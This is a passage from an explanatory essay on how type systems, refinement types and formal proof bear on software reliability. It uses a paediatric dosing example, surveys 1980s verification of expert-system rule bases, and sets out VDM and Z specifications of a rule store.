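# Type systems and formal proof as means to more reliable AI systems

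## What does a type system guarantee, and what does a proof add?

A type system is a set of rules that assign each part of a program a kind of value, such as a number, text or a list, and reject programs that combine those kinds wrongly. A formal proof is an argument that a program meets a written specification, set out so that a machine can check every step. Both can work on a program's text before anyone runs it, so they can cover inputs that no tester would think to try. AI developers long made little use of either, from the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s to today's neural networks. Whether using them more would make AI systems more reliable depends on what they guarantee for any program and on what "reliable" means.

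A small dosing program will show the differences. It multiplies a patient's weight by 15 mg per kilogram and returns the result, capped at 1,000 mg. A 20 kg child gets 300 mg. An 80 kg adult gets 1,000 mg, because the multiplication gives 1,200 mg, which is over the cap. The numbers are invented, but hospitals use similar rules. *Using a computerized provider order entry system to meet the unique prescribing needs of children* (Ferranti, Horvath and colleagues, 2011) describes the ordering software at Duke University Hospital, where some rules for the antibiotic ampicillin prescribe 100 mg per kilogram up to a maximum single dose of 1 g.

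### Checking before the run and during it

Suppose an admission form sends a dosing program the text "20" where it needs the number 20. In a language with static typing, the programmer declares, or the compiler infers, that the dosing function has the type number → number, meaning it takes a number and returns one. The type checker then finds the call that supplies text and rejects the program before it runs.

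A dynamically typed language checks types while the program runs. In Python, for example, multiplying the text "20" by the whole number 15 is legal and yields "20" repeated fifteen times. The error surfaces one step later, when the program compares that text with the number 1,000, and only if some patient's order reaches that line.

Stopping with an error is still much better than carrying on. Brown University's *Safety and Soundness*, a chapter of a programming textbook, calls a language safe if it never applies an operation to data for which that operation has no meaning. Safety in this sense is separate from static typing. Java has both. Python is safe without static types because it checks operations as the program runs. C has static types but is unsafe, because a program that has passed the checker can still read the bytes of one kind of value as if they were another.

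The common terms "strongly typed" and "weakly typed" are best avoided. Brown University calls them poorly defined and misleading, since they conflate how much a language checks, when it checks, and whether anyone has proved that the checks work.

### Soundness

A type checker reads only the program's text, yet its verdict amounts to a prediction about every future run. What entitles anyone to trust the prediction is a theorem called type soundness, which says that a program accepted by the checker never commits the errors its types rule out. The usual proof has two parts. In the notation of the blog post *The Guarantees Your Type System Makes*, where e is an expression, τ its type, Γ the list of variables in scope with their types (∅ if there are none), and an arrow a single step of computation, they read:

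- Progress: if ∅ ⊢ e : τ, then either e is a finished value or there is some e′ such that e → e′.
- Preservation: if Γ ⊢ e : τ and e → e′, then Γ ⊢ e′ : τ.

Progress means that a well-typed program is either finished or can take another step. Preservation means that taking a step leaves the program's type unchanged. Neither guarantees much alone, but together they ensure that a well-typed program never gets stuck in a state for which the language has no rule. For example, the expression min(15 × 20, 1000) has the type number and is unfinished, so by progress it can take a step, to min(300, 1000). By preservation that expression also has the type number, so by progress it can step again, to 300, which by preservation is still a number.

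The theorem allows a well-typed program to run forever without producing an answer. It also allows the program to stop with an error from an agreed list, such as an array index out of range, because ordinary type systems cannot settle those cases in advance. According to Brown University, the list is useful because any error missing from it provably cannot occur.

Some popular languages lack even this much. In Rust, dividing by zero halts the program with a defined error, but the C standard leaves the outcome undefined. *The Guarantees Your Type System Makes* describes a C program that divides ten by zero. When compiled by Clang with optimisation on, it printed 151705912 and ended normally. A dosing program that did the same would be more dangerous than one that crashed. TypeScript, which adds static types to JavaScript, is deliberately unsound so that it can describe the untidy programs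 people have already written. Passing the type checker therefore guarantees different things in different languages.

### Units and ranges

Even in a sound language, the type number → number describes a dosing rule only very loosely. If another part of the hospital's software stores weights in pounds and passes on 44 for a child who weighs about 20 kg, the program still type-checks but returns 660 mg, more than double the correct 300 mg.

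A rich type system, one that can state more than basic kinds of data, can catch this by putting the unit in the type. Microsoft's *Units of Measure in F#* introduces this feature for the F# language and opens with the example of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, lost in 1999 because of a confusion between metric and English units. The compiler works out the units of each calculation. Multiplying 15 mg/kg by a weight in kg gives mg, which is what the function should return. If the weight is in pounds, the result is in mg·lb/kg, and the compiler rejects the program until somebody inserts a conversion. The programmer only has to label the constants and inputs, and the compiler infers the rest. Microsoft's *Units of Measure (F#)* explains that the units exist only during checking, so they do not slow the program down.

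However, types can't detect a wrong weight entered by the user. If a nurse types 44 into a box labelled "kg", the program treats it as 44 kg, whatever the child actually weighs. Duke's system checks for such errors while it runs. According to Ferranti and colleagues, it compares each weight with growth curves and warns if a child's weight is below the 3rd percentile or above the 97th. It also warns if the weight differs by about 10% from the last one on record.

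Now suppose the programmer forgets the ceiling. The units are right, and the 80 kg adult gets 1,200 mg. To catch this, a type has to restrict the values themselves, and a refinement type does so by attaching a condition to an ordinary type. Jhala and Vazou (2020), in *Refinement Types*, motivate the idea with faults that pass through ordinary checkers: a division by zero, a product of two matrices whose dimensions do not fit, a date made of three valid integers that names no real day. In their style, and working in whole kilograms and milligrams, the dosing function gets the type

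{w : int | w > 0} → {d : int | d ≤ 1000}

which requires a positive weight from the caller and guarantees a dose no higher than the ceiling.

To check the function, the type checker turns this into a proof obligation, a statement that must be true for the program to count as correct. Without a ceiling, the obligation is that for every w, if w > 0 then 15w ≤ 1000. The checker passes this to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. The solver looks for a counterexample, a w with w > 0 and 15w > 1000. It finds w = 67, which gives a dose of 1,005 mg, so the checker rejects the function. Once the programmer adds the ceiling, the function has two branches. One runs only when 15w ≤ 1000, and the other returns exactly 1,000. Neither branch has a counterexample, so the function passes for every possible weight, including weights that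 were never tested.

This automation limits what the conditions can express. Jhala and Vazou confine them to a simple logic, essentially linear arithmetic without "for all" or "there exists", so that the question is always decidable, meaning that a procedure is guaranteed to answer yes or no. Other tools, such as Dafny and F\*, allow richer conditions and rely on the solver's heuristics, which may fail on a true statement for reasons that are hard for the programmer to trace. Even a simple calculation can fall outside the restricted logic. Fifteen times an unknown weight is linear, but if the program looks up the rate in a table, the dose is the product of two unknowns, which is not linear.

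Programmers must also write more. Inference can fill in many of the intermediate conditions, but programmers have to state the interesting ones, and some are accepted without proof. Liquid Haskell, a refinement checker for Haskell, provides the keyword "assume" for conditions on functions it cannot examine. *Refinement-Types Driven Development* (2025) explains that the tool relies on such a condition wherever the program calls the function, but never checks that the function satisfies it.

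### Types as specifications, programs as proofs

A function that returns 500 mg for every patient also satisfies the type above, because the condition d ≤ 1000 only partly specifies the dose. A full specification would say that d equals the smaller of 15w and 1,000, and a refinement type can state a rule this simple. Specification gets harder when the property involves functions the programmer has defined or structures of any size, such as the property that a treatment schedule, however long, never exceeds a daily total, or that a sorting routine returns the same items in sorted order.

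Dependent types can express such properties. A dependent type is a type that mentions a value, such as "a list of length n". In proof checkers such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), which are built on dependent types, a mathematical statement is a type, and the values of that type are the proofs of the statement. For example, the claim that dose(w) ≤ 1000 for every weight w is the type of functions that take any w and return a proof that dose(w) ≤ 1000 for that w. Writing such a function proves the claim because the function gives a proof for any weight. Similarly, a proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of each, and a proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The type therefore acts as the specification, the program acts as the proof, and checking the proof is ordinary type checking. *Refinement Reflection* (2016) brings the same idea into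 Haskell, where general statements become function types and their proofs are Haskell functions.

But the function must finish. A function that loops forever could have any type, and so would "prove" anything. Proof languages therefore accept only functions that the checker can show will finish.

The larger difficulty is the labour of writing proofs. No procedure can find a proof for every true statement in a logic this rich, so a person or, lately, an AI system has to supply one, and for serious software it can be much longer than the program. Checking a finished proof is mechanical, so even a proof from an untrustworthy author deserves trust, provided that the checker is sound.

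Programmers can choose how much to prove about each part of a program, and most stop well short of a full proof. They can also keep the specification separate from the types. Engineers have long written specifications in notations such as VDM and Z and proved that programs meet them. Rich types can specify which files or services a piece of code may use, as well as describe its data.

Neither type checking nor a proof that a program meets its specification can catch an error in the specification itself. Suppose the safe ceiling for the drug is 750 mg, but the committee that wrote the rule set it at 1,000. The program implements the rule, the types fit, and a complete proof shows that the dose is always the smaller of 15w and 1,000. Every patient above 50 kg still gets too much, because the proof doesn't establish that the rule is safe for patients. The right ceiling can also change. Ferranti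 and colleagues report that Duke had more than 2,300 dosing rules for 375 medications by July 2009, and that its staff revised them every two years in light of new clinical evidence.

### Correct is not the same as reliable

A program is correct if it meets its written specification, and it either does or does not. Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, a report for NASA, defines reliability, by contrast, as the probability that a program runs without failure for a specified time under specified circumstances. A failure is a departure from what the user requires, and a fault is the defect in the program that causes it. A fault may remain in the code for years without causing a failure.

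A program's reliability depends as much on how it is used as on its code. In Rushby's illustration, the same text editor has a reliability of 0.97 over eight hours when a secretary uses it and 0.83 when a hacker does, because the hacker runs into more of its faults. If failures arrive at a constant rate φ, reliability over a time t is e^(−φt), so the two figures correspond to about one failure in 260 hours of use and one in 43.

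Software failure can be described with probabilities even though a program given the same input in the same state does the same thing every time. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, argue that the uncertainty comes from our not knowing which inputs will come next, or which untried inputs would trigger a fault that we could fix if we knew about it.

The dosing program with the wrong ceiling has been proved correct, but its reliability depends on the patients. It is reliable on a ward of small children, because none of them reaches 50 kg, and fails on most orders on an adult ward.

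A bad specification is the most obvious reason a proved program might be unreliable, but there are others. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, raise two problems with relying on proofs. The first is that people and proof software can make mistakes in proofs, and finding a mistake doesn't show how often the program will fail. They expected better tools to greatly reduce this problem. They considered the second more fundamental, which is that a proof concerns a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may not match the real thing. The refinement check above, for instance, treats integers as able to grow without limit. On a machine whose integers wrap round to negative values when they get too large, the check holds only if someone has also shown that 15w stays in range.

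A program can also have many faults and still be very reliable, because faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each produced an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. If a program has 90 faults and 30 are of this kind, removing all 30 prevents about one failure every 167 years. Users will notice no difference if one of the remaining faults causes a failure every week.

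Testing tends to find the frequent faults early, so further testing improves reliability less and less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total running time on test grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, report that in two releases of a large commercial system, almost all the faults found before release were in modules that then showed almost no faults in use. Those modules had probably been tested more, though no data on testing effort were available to confirm this. Whatever the reason, the number of faults found is a poor guide to how a program will behave.

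The same goes for types and proofs. A type checker removes every fault in a certain class, however often those faults would have caused failures. Confusing pounds with kilograms would have spoiled nearly every order from the system that stored pounds, but the missing ceiling affects only patients of 67 kg and above, who are rare in a children's hospital. We can therefore learn little about the gain in reliability from counting rejected programs until someone also measures how often their faults would have caused failures.

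The case for proof is stronger where a single failure is intolerable, because testing for long enough to show the required reliability is impractical. Littlewood and Strigini show that if an observer starts with no prior opinion and watches a program run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it survives a further t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half. For even odds of lasting a billion hours, roughly the reliability demanded of flight controls in civil aircraft, the test would have to last a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. A proof can rule out a whole class of failures without such a test. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of none for which it already did.

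All of this assumes that people can recognise a failure. Rushby lists three conditions that undermine reliability figures: doubt about what counts as a failure, a change in use between testing and operation, and software that keeps changing. He says all three are characteristic of much AI development.

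## Why were knowledge-based systems built without types?

Rushby assessed knowledge-based systems for NASA. These are AI programs that apply an inference engine to explicitly written facts and rules. The best-known kind is the expert system, which stands in for a human specialist. In the 1980s, developers usually wrote knowledge-based systems in Lisp, Prolog or a rule language with a ready-made engine. These languages did not normally check types before a program ran. Developers had good reasons to work without such checks at first, but fewer once the systems left the laboratory.

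### Rules and the engine that runs them

*A Language for Rule-based Systems* (Kiper, 1988) divides a rule-based system into three parts. The rule base is a collection of statements of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". The fact base holds everything the system currently treats as true, whether supplied by a user or derived by a rule. The inference engine is an ordinary program that compares the conditions with the facts, lists the rules whose conditions hold, and chooses one to carry out ("fire").

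Suppose a hospital replaced its dosing program with rules. One rule is "if the patient is under 12, then the patient's group is child", and another is "if the patient's group is child, then work out the dose by weight". A forward-chaining engine starts from the facts. Given an age of 6, it fires the first rule and records the group as "child", which allows the second rule to fire. A backward-chaining engine starts from the question of how to work out the dose. It finds the second rule, sees that it needs the patient's group, and turns to the first rule, which requires it to ask for the age. In both cases, the programmer doesn't specify the order in which the rules run.

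An expert system shell is an engine that contains no expert knowledge until a developer adds rules. Kiper worked with CLIPS, a shell from NASA's Johnson Space Center with a syntax close to Lisp's.

Now suppose the second rule uses "paediatric" where the first uses "child". Python at least stops with an error when a program compares text with a number, but here both rules are well formed, so the engine reports no error. No fact matches "paediatric", so the second rule never fires, and the patient gets a dose from some other rule or none at all.

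### The case for leaving types out

Developers of expert systems often started without knowing what they were building. Preece's *Building the Right System Right* describes projects in which users cannot say what they want and experts cannot say what they know, so the developer has to build prototypes to find out. A type declaration specifies which kinds of thing exist and what values they can take, which the developer was still trying to discover.

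A doctor who watches a prototype go wrong may realise that "child" should be split into three age groups. In an untyped rule language, the developer adds a rule that mentions "infant" and runs the system again. With declared types, the developer first has to revise the declarations, and perhaps every rule that relied on them, even though the new distinction may soon be dropped. Kiper, who wanted types, concedes that flexible languages let researchers show quickly whether an idea was feasible, and that they lost little if it was not.

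Lisp and Prolog suited this way of working. A Lisp program is a list that other programs can read and change, so a developer could build a new rule language inside Lisp and have the system explain a conclusion by printing the rules it used. Prolog had backward chaining built in. *Design Issues in a Minimal Language* (Fickas, Doerry and colleagues, 1988) argued that expert systems needed smaller languages, and offered one that adds objects and rules to Scheme, a deliberately sparse dialect of Lisp.

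Some rule bases also tolerated imprecision. The developers of MYCIN, which gave advice on bacterial infections, varied the numbers that expressed confidence in each rule, and Rushby reports that the exact values made little difference. If moderate errors in the rules leave the advice unchanged, a developer may improve the system more by adding knowledge than by tidying the notation. But a misspelt condition is more serious than a slightly wrong confidence value, because it can disable a rule rather than just weaken or strengthen it.

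The argument from exploration applies to prototypes, but Rushby objected that people were releasing prototypes as products. He quoted the software engineer David Parnas, who said that developers of such programs add a rule whenever they meet a case that the old rules don't handle, and end up with a program whose behaviour is hard to predict. Kiper found that rule bases of 200 rules were quite common and that some approached 1,000. One variable could hold several kinds of data within a single rule, and he thought the resulting errors would be hard to find in a large system.

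Habit also played a part. Rushby cites Green and Keyes, who described a vicious circle in which nobody required developers to verify expert systems because nobody knew how, nobody knew how because nobody had done it, and nobody did it because nobody required it.

### Rushby's redundancy argument

A checker that reads a program without running it has no direct access to what the programmer meant. According to Rushby, it can find a fault only where the program indicates that intent in two ways that disagree. If a programmer declares a variable to be an integer and then assigns text to it, the declaration or the assignment must be wrong. Without the declaration, the checker would have nothing to compare the assignment with.

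Types are one source of this redundancy, but conventional languages have others. For example, a checker can look for a variable that the programmer declared and never used, or a loop that runs past the declared end of an array. Rushby cites experiments in which searching for such anomalies was among the most effective ways to test conventional software.

Lisp and Prolog gave a checker little information, and rule languages usually gave even less. Almost any collection of well-formed rules could be a sensible knowledge base. If one rule refers to "paediatric" patients and another uses a different name for the same group, the mismatch looks wrong to us because we know what both rules were meant to cover. The rule base doesn't list the possible patient groups, so a checker can't rule out that "paediatric" is a separate group whose members some user will enter by hand.

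Rushby therefore recommended more structured languages for rule-based systems, noting that typed functional languages were already common and that similar proposals existed for logic programming. The objection that types slow exploration was also weaker by then, because compilers for functional languages such as ML could infer most types without declarations. Experienced builders had described knowledge engineering as little more than software engineering. If so, Rushby wrote, the lack of support for strong typing, modules and information hiding was "inexcusable", and so was the lack of a precise semantics, an exact account of what a set of rules means. He compared the notations of AI to the programming languages of the 1960s, whose designers had put power and convenience first.

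He did not expect better notation to be enough. He thought production rules, like assembly language, were good for instructing a machine but poor for expressing thoughts. He wanted developers to write an explicit model of the domain and derive the rules from it. For critical applications, he advised abandoning rule bases that were not based on a causal model.

Some of Rushby's evidence came from Pearce, who compared two programs for diagnosing faults in a satellite's electrical power system. The first had 110 hand-written rules. A rule checker found seven problems in it, and it correctly diagnosed 10 of 14 simulated failures. The second, which a program had generated from a model of the power system, had 75 rules. It raised no warnings, diagnosed all 14 failures and took half as long to develop. The test was small, and the second system may have done better because the model contained more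 knowledge, regardless of the notation used. The comparison supports Rushby's case for explicit models more than his case for types.

### Looking for redundancy elsewhere

The languages offered so little redundancy that people who wrote checkers for rule bases had to find it elsewhere. TEIRESIAS, the first attempt, used patterns across MYCIN's existing rules, such as which attributes usually appeared together. If every rule that mentioned two particular attributes also mentioned the patient's age, and a doctor added a rule that mentioned those two but not age, TEIRESIAS asked the doctor whether to add a condition on age.

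Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe built a more systematic checker at Stanford in 1982 for ONCOCIN, an expert system for cancer treatment. It grouped rules by the attribute they set, then tabulated every combination of their conditions. Two rules with the same conditions but different conclusions were in conflict, and a combination that no rule covered suggested a missing rule.

Three yes-or-no conditions give only eight combinations, but the number grows very fast. *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) describes a rule base with 49 attributes of three values each, for which this method would have to generate about 2.4 × 10²³ combinations. The paper's checker, COVER, needed only about 11,000, because it used only attributes that the existing rules already connected and checked small combinations first. COVER can therefore fail to detect a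 missing rule that would connect attributes that no existing rule connects.

CHECK, which Lockheed developed in 1985 for its own shell, compared every pair of rules in the rule base. It added tests for circular chains of rules, conclusions that were never used, and attribute values outside the permitted set. The last test requires someone to list each attribute's permitted values, which amounts to declaring a simple type.

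Lockheed's next tool, EVA, took this much further. In *Building Validation Tools For Knowledge-Based Systems*, Stachowitz, Chang and colleagues describe a separate language in which developers could declare legal values, numerical ranges and the kinds of thing a relation applies to. In their example, the relation "murderer of" must hold between two people. Snoopy is a dog, so EVA rejects the fact that Charlie is Snoopy's murderer. They call this strong data-type checking. EVA also checked the declarations against each other. If every child is a person, and a person's age must be from 1 to 110, then the age range for children can't be 0 to 12, because that includes 0.

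EVA thus added types to rule languages that lacked them. Its other checks went beyond ordinary typing, as did most of what the earlier tools looked for:

| Anomaly | Example | Would an ordinary static type checker catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal value | A rule tests for the group "paediatric" when the declared groups are "adult" and "child" | Yes |
| Wrong kind of argument | A dog appears in a relation between persons | Yes |
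| Unusable conclusion | A rule concludes "profesor", a name that appears nowhere else | Yes, if the language requires declared names |
| Missing value | Rules cover the sizes "small" and "large" but not "medium" | Some compilers give a warning |
| Subsumed rule | "If a professor, then faculty" makes "if a tenured professor, then faculty" unnecessary | No |
| Circular rules | "If p then q" and "if q then p" | No |
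| Conflicting rules | "If p then q" and "if p then not q" | No |

An anomaly isn't always a fault. Some developers deliberately include both a general rule and a more specific one, and rely on the engine to try the specific rule first. Preece and colleagues point out that this may break if someone moves the rules to an engine that tries them in a different order.

### A contradiction that no pair of rules reveals

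CHECK and the ONCOCIN checker looked for conflicts only between pairs of rules. Rushby shows why this is too little with a small rule base, of which four rules matter here:

- If P or Q, then A.
- If Q or R, then B.
- If A, then D.
- If B, then not D.

Only the last two rules have contradictory conclusions. A checker that compares rules in pairs finds no conflict between them, because their conditions, A and B, are different, and it finds nothing wrong with any other pair. Yet if Q is true, the first two rules yield A and B, and the last two then yield D and not D.

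To find the contradiction, a checker has to trace each conclusion back to the inputs, as Bellman and Walter proposed. D follows from "P or Q", and not D follows from "Q or R". The rules are safe only if these two conditions can never both hold, but they both hold whenever Q is true or P and R are both true. KB-Reducer, which AT&T Bell Laboratories developed in 1987, automated this tracing by working out the smallest sets of inputs that lead to each conclusion. This more powerful check was slow, taking ten hours of computing for one base of 570 rules, according to Preece and colleagues.

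An ordinary type checker would accept all four rules, because P, Q, R, A, B and D are true-or-false attributes and every rule uses them as such. A refinement type could express the missing requirement that permitted inputs must never imply both D and not D, but somebody would have to state it. The checker would then have to prove that "P or Q" and "Q or R" cannot both be true, and its solver would find the counterexample in which Q is true.

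Rushby recommended much the same kind of solver in 1988. Bellman and Walter had used several pages of algebra to analyze rules that set an attribute to "high", "medium" or "false", depending on a whole number and a yes-or-no condition. When the condition was false, a number above 20 gave "high", one from 7 to 20 gave "medium", and one below 6 gave "false", so no rule covered 6. Rushby tried to prove that the rules covered every case using EHDM, a verification system that could decide statements of logic and simple arithmetic, and the proof failed. When he changed "below 6" to "6 or below", EHDM found the proof in a couple of seconds. A type checker that tested only whether the input was an integer would have accepted both versions.

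His more basic complaint was that none of the existing tools formally defined "consistent". Ordinary logic doesn't supply the right definition. It counts the four rules above as consistent because all of them are true when P, Q, R, A and B are false. The rules clash only when an engine applies them to an input such as Q. Preece and Shinghal, in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, later disputed his claim that the theory was poorly understood. They define the permitted inputs separately and call rules contradictory if some permitted input leads to incompatible conclusions. This answers his objection for rules that only draw conclusions, but many real systems also used rules to carry out steps in a set order, and the checkers' results were less dependable for those rules.

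### Typed rule and logic languages

Kiper set out to add types to the rule language itself. His design, SEES (Software Engineering of Expert Systems), would declare each variable's name and type before the rule that uses it. It would also divide the rule base into packages, each declaring which shared facts it reads and which it may change. A maintainer could then see what a change might affect without reading every rule. Kiper planned to translate SEES programs into CLIPS so that developers could compare the two versions, but in 1988 he was still defining the language and had no results to report.

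The European patent *Modular expert system and method for modularizing a set of rules* (1998), which goes back to a US application of July 1990, describes a compiled expert system with modules and declarations for strong typing at compile time. Another approach was to use a statically typed language instead of the usual AI languages. Under a US Navy contract in the 1980s, Software Architecture and Engineering designed a set of packages in one such language, Ada, partly so that developers could translate Lisp-based AI applications into it.

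Logic programming went further, at least in theory. In 1984, Alan Mycroft and Richard O'Keefe published a type system for Prolog based on the one in ML. A programmer declares the types that each relation accepts, and a type variable lets one relation for joining lists work on lists of anything. They proved that a well-typed question put to a well-typed program stays well typed at every step, which is a counterpart of preservation. This is particularly useful in Prolog, where a question with the wrong kind of argument often just fails, and the user can't tell that failure from a genuine "no".

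Two later languages, Gödel and Mercury, had types from the start. They also dealt with features such as Prolog's "cut", a command that discards alternatives the program has not yet tried. Rushby thought such features made Prolog's meaning as obscure as that of any conventional language. Besides types, Mercury's compiler checks which arguments a program must supply and how many answers a call can have. But this strictness is awkward for exploratory work. A Mercury program's rules are fixed when it is compiled, while a Prolog program can add rules to itself as it runs, which is convenient when an expert is still explaining the domain.

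Types entered everyday knowledge-based systems more often through their data. Frame languages store facts in records called frames, whose fields, or slots, can carry restrictions. In KEE, a commercial system of the 1980s, a developer could name the class from which a slot's values had to come. CLIPS later allowed similar restrictions. By version 6.0, a developer could give a slot a type, a list of permitted values or a numerical range, which CLIPS could check as it loaded the rules. Such declarations would catch the "paediatric" rule, but a developer in a hurry could leave them out.

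### What the checkers found in practice

Preece reviewed five studies of how well people could find faults in knowledge-based systems. The studies compared checkers, testing and manual inspection, but none compared a typed rule language with an untyped one. The closest evidence on types comes from checks that do part of what a type checker does.

In one of the five, Preece and Shinghal ran COVER on rule bases that the developers had tested, considered finished and delivered to users, and it still found errors. COVER's integrity checks looked for conditions that nothing could satisfy, conclusions that nothing used, and inputs that no rule mentioned. Preece and Shinghal judged these checks the most useful because they were the fastest and the anomalies they found were very likely to be real errors. They noted that many popular commercial tools had no such checks. In *Validation of Knowledge-Based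 Systems*, a survey of the field, Preece reports that the integrity checks found the highest percentage of faults in the systems examined.

Declared names and value sets would expose many of the same faults, which is encouraging for types. But the two categories don't match exactly, as a fault in a NASA system shows. The system diagnosed failures in the jet-propelled backpack that astronauts wore on spacewalks. One rule was meant to report that the automatic attitude hold had failed to correct a roll, but its conditions required the gyro to be on and the hold to be off, when the hold should have been on. COVER caught the mistake because this combination had been declared impossible, so the rule could never fire. A simple type would not have caught it, because "off" is a legal value for the hold. A richer type could have prevented the mistake by giving the gyro an "on" setting only while the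 hold is on.

Types might have been more useful in DISPLAN, a care-planning system for Britain's health service. One rule set a homeless patient's value for "going home" to "no". Another marked every category of home assessment, including "going home", as "irrelevant" for homeless patients. COVER reported the contradiction. If the developers had restricted "going home" to "yes" and "no", a type checker could have rejected the second rule without comparing it with the first.

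Kirani, Zualkernan and Tsai at the University of Minnesota got less favourable results when they planted faults in a 41-rule system for chip manufacturing. A checker that compared pairs of rules found 38% of the faults introduced in the specification, 27% of those in the design and 19% of those in the implementation. Tests based on what the system was supposed to do found 75%, 92% and 62%. Preece thinks the comparison favoured testing, because the system was small enough to test exhaustively, and notes that the checker was of the most basic kind. The study doesn't show how many faults the checker found that testing missed, which a developer would need to know before using both.

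All these studies counted anomalies or faults, which are weak evidence of how often a system would have failed in use. Rushby wrote in 1988 that there seemed to be no systematic failure data for any AI software, and that without such data nobody could safely assume that the reliability models for conventional programs would apply. Ten years later, Preece still found that very little was known about how well the checking methods worked, and proposed that researchers collect data across a representative set of projects.

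## What did VDM, Z and later proofs do for ordinary software?

Rushby complained that nobody had formally defined what rule-base checkers were supposed to detect. Developers of ordinary software already had notations for such definitions. The best known, VDM and Z, describe a program's data with sets and its operations with logical conditions. Their record is the nearest precedent for using specification and proof to make AI programs more reliable.

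VDM, the Vienna Development Method, came from IBM's laboratory in Vienna. In the 1960s, researchers there wrote a formal description of PL/I, a very large programming language. In the early 1970s they began a PL/I compiler for a machine that IBM never built. In *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK*, Jones and Thomas (2020) recount how the work on languages survived in books, while Jones and others at IBM's Hursley laboratory in England developed a version of VDM for programs in general. Jones's textbook on it appeared in 1980. He was then sharing an office in Oxford with Jean-Raymond Abrial, who was experimenting with the notation that became Z.

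### A store of rules in VDM

Suppose the hospital wants a store of rules in which every conclusion must be a legal value. The legal values are "child" and "adult", so nobody should be able to add a rule that concludes "paediatric". A VDM specification could read:

```
Rule :: condition  : Condition
        conclusion : Value

state Store of
  legal : set of Value
  rules : set of Rule
inv mk_Store(legal, rules) ==
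  forall r in set rules & r.conclusion in set legal
end

ADD (r : Rule)
ext rd legal : set of Value
    wr rules : set of Rule
pre  r.conclusion in set legal
post rules = rules~ union {r}
```

The state has two parts, the legal values and the rules. The line beginning "inv" gives the invariant, a condition that must hold in every state the program can reach. Here it requires every rule's conclusion to be legal. The operation ADD may read the legal values and change the rules. Its precondition must be true before anyone calls it, and its postcondition relates the new rules to the old ones, which VDM writes as "rules~". The specification leaves the programmer to decide how to store the rules and in what order.

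VDM then requires a proof that the operation is possible. For every store that satisfies the invariant, and every rule that satisfies the precondition, there must be a resulting store that satisfies both the postcondition and the invariant:

∀ legal, rules, r: inv(legal, rules) ∧ r.conclusion ∈ legal ⇒ ∃ rules′: rules′ = rules ∪ {r} ∧ inv(legal, rules′)

The proof is short. The new store contains only the old rules and r. The old rules have legal conclusions by the invariant, and r has one by the precondition. Without the precondition, the proof fails for r, and a rule that concludes "paediatric" is a counterexample.

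Obligations like this are more useful when the mistake is harder to see. Suppose the doctors split "child" into three age groups, and the developers write an operation, RETIRE, that removes an old value from the legal set. RETIRE doesn't change the rules, so the developers could easily miss that if some rule still concludes "child", no resulting store satisfies the invariant. The failed proof leads them to the missing precondition, that no remaining rule concludes the value they are retiring.

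### The same store in Z

Z groups declarations and conditions into named units called schemas. Below, ℙ means "a set of", and the function "conclusion", defined elsewhere, gives each rule's conclusion.

```
Store
  legal : ℙ VALUE
  rules : ℙ RULE
  ─────────────────────────────────
  ∀ r : rules • conclusion(r) ∈ legal

AddRule
  ΔStore
  new? : RULE
  ─────────────────────────────────
  rules′ = rules ∪ {new?}
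  legal′ = legal
```

ΔStore includes two copies of the Store schema, one for the state before the operation and one, marked with primes, for the state after. Each copy includes the invariant. The question mark labels an input.

AddRule has no separate precondition, so the developer has to calculate it by finding the stores and inputs for which a valid after-state exists. The new rule will be in rules′, so its conclusion must be in legal′, which equals legal. The precondition is therefore that the conclusion is already legal. A developer who expected AddRule to handle any rule has found a missing case, and can add a schema, RejectRule, that leaves the store unchanged and reports an error. The full operation is then AddRule ∨ RejectRule. In *Formal Design Methods*, Stepney uses the same technique for a table that may be full, and counts building large specifications from small schemas among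 Z's great strengths. VDM has no equivalent, which makes its specifications harder to divide into modules.

The last line of AddRule is easy to forget, but it is needed because Z does not assume that unmentioned variables stay the same. Without that line, the calculated precondition is true for every rule, and a program that received a "paediatric" rule could silently add "paediatric" to the legal values and still meet the specification.

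### From specification to code

Refinement turns a specification into a program in steps, each with its own proof obligations. Suppose the programmer keeps the rules in an array a with a counter n. A function maps the array back to the set it represents in the specification: rules = {a[1], …, a[n]}. The programmer has to prove that every store the specification allows has an array to represent it, and that the code does what the specification requires when this function maps its arrays to sets. Writing r into a[n+1] and adding one to n meets the second obligation, because the new array represents the old set plus r.

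An array with 1,000 places fails the first test because the specification allows a store of 1,001 rules. The developers must either choose another representation or add a limit to the specification.

At the level of code, the proof uses statements of the form {P} S {Q}, which Tony Hoare introduced in 1969. Such a statement means that if P holds before the program fragment S runs, Q holds when S finishes. A refinement may accept more inputs than the specification requires or guarantee more about the result, but it may not accept fewer inputs or guarantee less.

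Stepney reports that developers rarely used refinement because it was tedious and difficult. Barroca and McDermid, in *Formal Methods*, found that most industrial projects wrote a formal specification and then programmed in the conventional way. Much of the evidence about VDM and Z therefore comes from projects that wrote careful specifications but proved little about their code.

### Coarse types and exact ones

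Both notations have types, but they differ in what they check with types and what they leave to proof. In Z a type is a maximal set, and each value belongs to exactly one type. The integers form a type, while the positive integers are only a subset of it. In the rule store, a Z type checker rejects a formula that puts a rule among the legal values, because RULE and VALUE are different types, but it accepts a rule that concludes "paediatric", because "paediatric" is a VALUE like any other. Types this coarse allow a program to type-check a whole specification automatically.

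VDM lets the developer attach an invariant to a type. For example, LegalRule could be the type of rules whose conclusion is "child" or "adult", and a rule concluding "paediatric" would then have the wrong type. But the invariant may be any logical condition, so no procedure can always decide whether a value belongs to the type, and full type checking needs proof. Refinement types, which came later, also attach conditions to types, but Jhala and Vazou restrict those conditions to a simple logic so that checking stays automatic.

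### The case against types in specifications

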